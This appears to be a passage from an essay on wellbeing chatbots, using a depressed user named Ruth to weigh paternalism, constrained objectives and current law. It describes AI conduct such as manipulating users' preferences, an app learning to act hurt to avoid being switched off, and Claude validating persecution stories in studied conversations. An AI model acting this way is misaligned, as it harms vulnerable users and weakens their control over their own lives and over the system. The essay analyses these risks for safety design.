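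An app could use the same idea modestly. In a good week in May, Ruth might write: "If I turn down three invitations running, ask me why. If I don't answer for a week, message my sister." Both the question and the message would be acceptable even if the app had misjudged her state. Letting the app lock her out of her bank account would be far more dangerous, because the app would have to be right about when she was ill. Ruth should also write her instructions with somebody other than the app and keep a copy elsewhere, since otherwise the app could influence the instructions meant to constrain it.

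All of this depends on the person having once been well. Someone with recurrent depression can compare what she wants when she is well with what she wants when she is depressed, but a woman who has despised herself since childhood has no healthy period to compare. A directive from her can only give the app the values she holds now.

### May anyone overrule her?

Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. The most widely accepted case for it involves people who don't know what they are doing. John Stuart Mill, who opposed most paternalism, thought it acceptable to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man didn't want to fall in the river. Depression can put someone in a similar position by making him wrongly certain that no treatment could help. If he refuses treatment because of that mistake, overruling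 him may help him get what he wants.

Ruth is harder to fit into this argument. She is like someone who knows about the bridge and thinks she ought to fall. Respecting her choice then looks uncomfortably like abandoning her, which friends don't usually do. Anderson and colleagues make a related point about chatbots. They think we trust a therapist or a mentor partly because she will tell us things we don't want to hear, and that treating autonomy as "do what I say" leaves a machine able only to comply or refuse. This is a good argument for disagreeing with people, but a much weaker one for overruling them. One of their comparisons, a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets, fits Ruth poorly because she is an adult.

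The standard argument against paternalism is that outsiders know less about a person's life than she does. This partly applies even to Ruth, who may be wrong about her worth but right that her sister is exhausting. Anderson and colleagues warn of another problem with control, reactance, in which people resist guidance because they feel that someone is restricting their freedom.

Stutzer offers a different argument, which would hold even if the system always knew best. He thinks people gain "procedural utility" from taking part in decisions, beyond what the decisions bring them. He cites a field experiment in which forty-nine Indonesian villages chose development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote of all the villagers, with the method assigned at random. The projects hardly differed, but people in the villages that voted directly were much more satisfied with them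 and more likely to call them fair. His own research with Bruno Frey found that rights to vote directly on policy were linked to higher life satisfaction, and that the link was stronger for citizens than for foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote.

The experiment is better evidence than the comparison of citizens with foreigners, because those two groups differ in many other ways. Neither study concerns depressed people, and choosing a road is unlike choosing treatment. But they make it plausible that calling her sister would do Ruth more good if she decided to do it herself than if the app arranged the call.

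A happiness maximiser could accept this and add participation to its score, but Stutzer would still object. He argues that under a policy of maximising reported wellbeing, citizens become "metric stations" that supply readings and have no say in how they are used. He would have people agree on fair rules first, then use happiness research to inform decisions within those rules. He also points out that a maximiser has no answer to questions such as whether to tax people more heavily if they adapt to taxes more easily. Ruth adapts to almost anything because she expects so little, so a system that allocated help by its effect on ratings might take a lot from her before her score changed.

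A further objection is that happiness is only conditionally valuable. On this view, held by the philosopher Jan-Willem van der Rijt, happiness is good when some further condition is met and may be worth nothing when it isn't. The idea goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who thought that the happiness of a person without a good will had no value to an impartial observer. If the condition is respect for the person, the contentment that the app produces by misleading Ruth every night doesn't count in its favour, however much of it there is.

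Kant's own condition would be a bad one to build into the app, because he connected happiness with being worthy of it, and Ruth's complaint is that she isn't. The condition should apply to how the system produces her happiness, never to whether she deserves any. Even then, it may be too strict. If a nurse lied to a terrified patient to get him through the night, she may have wronged him, but it seems false that his relief was worth nothing. The view does support limiting the means a system may use, however much happiness other means would produce.

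It can be reasonable to steer someone whose judgement is badly impaired, if the steering is as brief as possible and the decision is made by a person who is accountable for it. It can also be reasonable to tell Ruth that she is wrong about herself. But neither is a reason to let software that scores itself on her happiness decide when to override her.

### An objective with limits

Suppose we divide what affects Ruth's score in two. Let *s* stand for the facts of her life, such as how often she sees her friends and how well she sleeps, and *z* for her standards and the way she reports on them. Let *z₀* be what *z* would have been if the app had behaved in some ordinary, trusted way. A designer could then write the objective as

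maximise expected W(*s*, *z₀*)

subject to

- influence on her preferences ≤ *b*,
- the app stops when she tells it to,
- the app acts only within the role she has chosen.

Anderson and colleagues similarly want developers to set explicit limits on manipulation during training. Unlike a penalty, a limit rules out an action regardless of how many points it would earn. If the app only lost 5 points for ignoring a request to stop, it would ignore Ruth whenever it expected to gain 6 by doing so.

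Using *z₀* means the app gets no credit for gains made by altering reports or standards. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how this could work. They call a part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by deliberately changing it. Training then rewards only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part.

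In their illustration, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary reward maximiser barges him into the river. The path-specific robot scores every option as though the person were still on the path, so barging gains it nothing and it goes the long way round. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

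The same method would help with Ruth's regret at seeing her friends once a month when she thought she ought to see them four times. If the calculation keeps her standard at four, the app can raise its score by helping her go out more, but not by persuading her that once is enough.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation of a system that recommends articles, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their version changed users' preferences more slowly than ordinary training did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the changes, and even random recommendations shifted tastes a little, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method removes the system's reason to influence people, but the system can still do so unintentionally, so the method is safe only where unintended influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues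 suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to such influence because people hear many competing views, though a lonely woman who talks mostly to one app hears fewer.

Two other problems are specific to cases like Ruth's. First, somebody has to estimate what her standards would have been without the app's influence, and for effects that unfold over several steps, no experiment can establish this without further assumptions. Second, the "no credit" rule applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If her opinion of herself is part of *z*, the app gets no credit when she stops thinking she is worthless, except through the effects on her friendships and sleep. That may be the right default. If Ruth wants to change how she sees herself, she could make it an explicit goal, and a clinician, rather than the app, could interview her and judge her progress.

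The bound *b* is meant to catch side effects. If *b* is zero, it becomes the constraint on preference change that Carroll and colleagues examined, and the app might have to do nothing. A larger *b* limits the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the app may move any user's self-regard by up to 1 point a year on a ten-point scale. The limit blocks Ruth's recovery from 2 to 7, but it lets the app make each of a thousand users slightly more dependent on it. A sensible version would keep *b* small for changes nobody asked for, and allow larger changes only towards an aim the user has agreed to and can withdraw from.

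An override works only if training doesn't reward the app for preventing its use. If training rewards long conversations, the app may learn to become more interesting, or to act hurt, just as Ruth is about to switch it off. The company could score an evening that she ends early as neutral, and keep the override outside the conversation. Depressed people will probably still use it less than they would like, since looking for a setting takes energy. A weekly message that asks whether to carry on, and treats no reply as "no", would suit some of them better than a button. For others, silence may be a sign that they need someone, which is a reason to let each user choose in advance what the app should do if they don't reply.

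Anderson and colleagues describe three roles a user could pick for the AI. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks it through with them, and a coach challenges them. Suppose Ruth asks for help with an email turning down a promotion. The concierge writes it. The collaborator asks what she would gain and lose by accepting. The coach reminds her that last month she wanted more interesting work, and asks whether she is refusing because she dislikes the job or because she thinks somebody better should have it. Whichever role she picks, she can still send the email.

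They want the coach to give a short reason for any pushback, tied to the user's own goals or to evidence, and to escalate gradually, from a nudge to a challenge to suggesting outside help. It should also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing reliance on the app for ordinary decisions, and mention them. This would help with Ruth, whose problem doesn't show in any single message, but the app would have to keep and analyse everything she says.

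Letting Ruth choose a role doesn't remove the original difficulty, because her low opinion of herself can affect that choice too. She might pick the concierge because she thinks she isn't worth a coach's time, or the coach because she hopes it will insult her. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can steer people even in an opt-in system, and they want auditors to check them. The company could at least offer every user a trial of each role and prohibit certain behaviour by the coach, whatever the user says she wants.

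### Measuring the loss of autonomy

Researchers have begun to measure how far current chatbots support or weaken people's control over their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential". Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rates were substantially higher when people talked about relationships or lifestyle. In some of these conversations, Claude validated users' stories of persecution or passed definitive moral judgement on people it knew only from users' descriptions. In others, it wrote complete personal messages on matters that depended on the user's values, and users seem to have sent them word for word.

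At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with ten million conversations a day could have as many as ten thousand such conversations daily. Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time, and that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it. The ratings result supports the worry about training on approval, and it comes from real users, whereas Williams and colleagues used simulated ones. The correlation may have other causes, since people could give higher ratings when a conversation is about something personal. A study of conversations also can't show what happened to anyone afterwards. Counting severe conversations would probably miss Ruth, because each of her three hundred evenings with the app might look harmless.

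*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests chatbots on six behaviours related to human agency, using language models to write and check users' questions and to grade the answers. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding the manipulation of users' values, the behaviour that matters most here, so the overall score alone would be misleading. Models that were more capable or better at following instructions did not consistently support agency better.

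A low mark for manipulating values is also hard to interpret in a case like Ruth's. If she tells a chatbot that people like her don't deserve friends, a grader could treat this as one of her values and mark the chatbot down for disputing it, or treat it as a symptom and mark the chatbot down for agreeing. The six scores can't show which reading is right, and a chatbot trained on them would learn whichever one the grading model applied.

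### What law and company rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, social or economic situation, or disability, which might well include lasting severe depression. According to the preamble, the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent.

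These bans would plainly cover an app that tricked depressed users into harming themselves. It is much less clear that they would cover one that slowly lowered Ruth's expectations. A regulator would have to show significant harm to a woman who says she is content, and trace it to a technique spread over hundreds of friendly conversations. It helps that the Act covers a technique's effect as well as its objective, because the regulator would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended that effect.

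The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and elsewhere generally requires whoever uses them to inform the people exposed to them. The rules would cover a machine like Hibbard's, which read happiness in faces and voices, but not software that inferred Ruth's mood from the words she typed, even though her words might reveal much more about her.

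California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. The law concentrates on emergencies, as do the statistics companies publish, so it would mostly not cover Ruth's evenings.

Companies' own rules go further on paper. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, for example by psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That last standard is sensible for most users,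 but it leaves open whether Ruth's judgement in January or in December should count. Both companies can also change their rules whenever they like, whereas a company that breaches the bans in the AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
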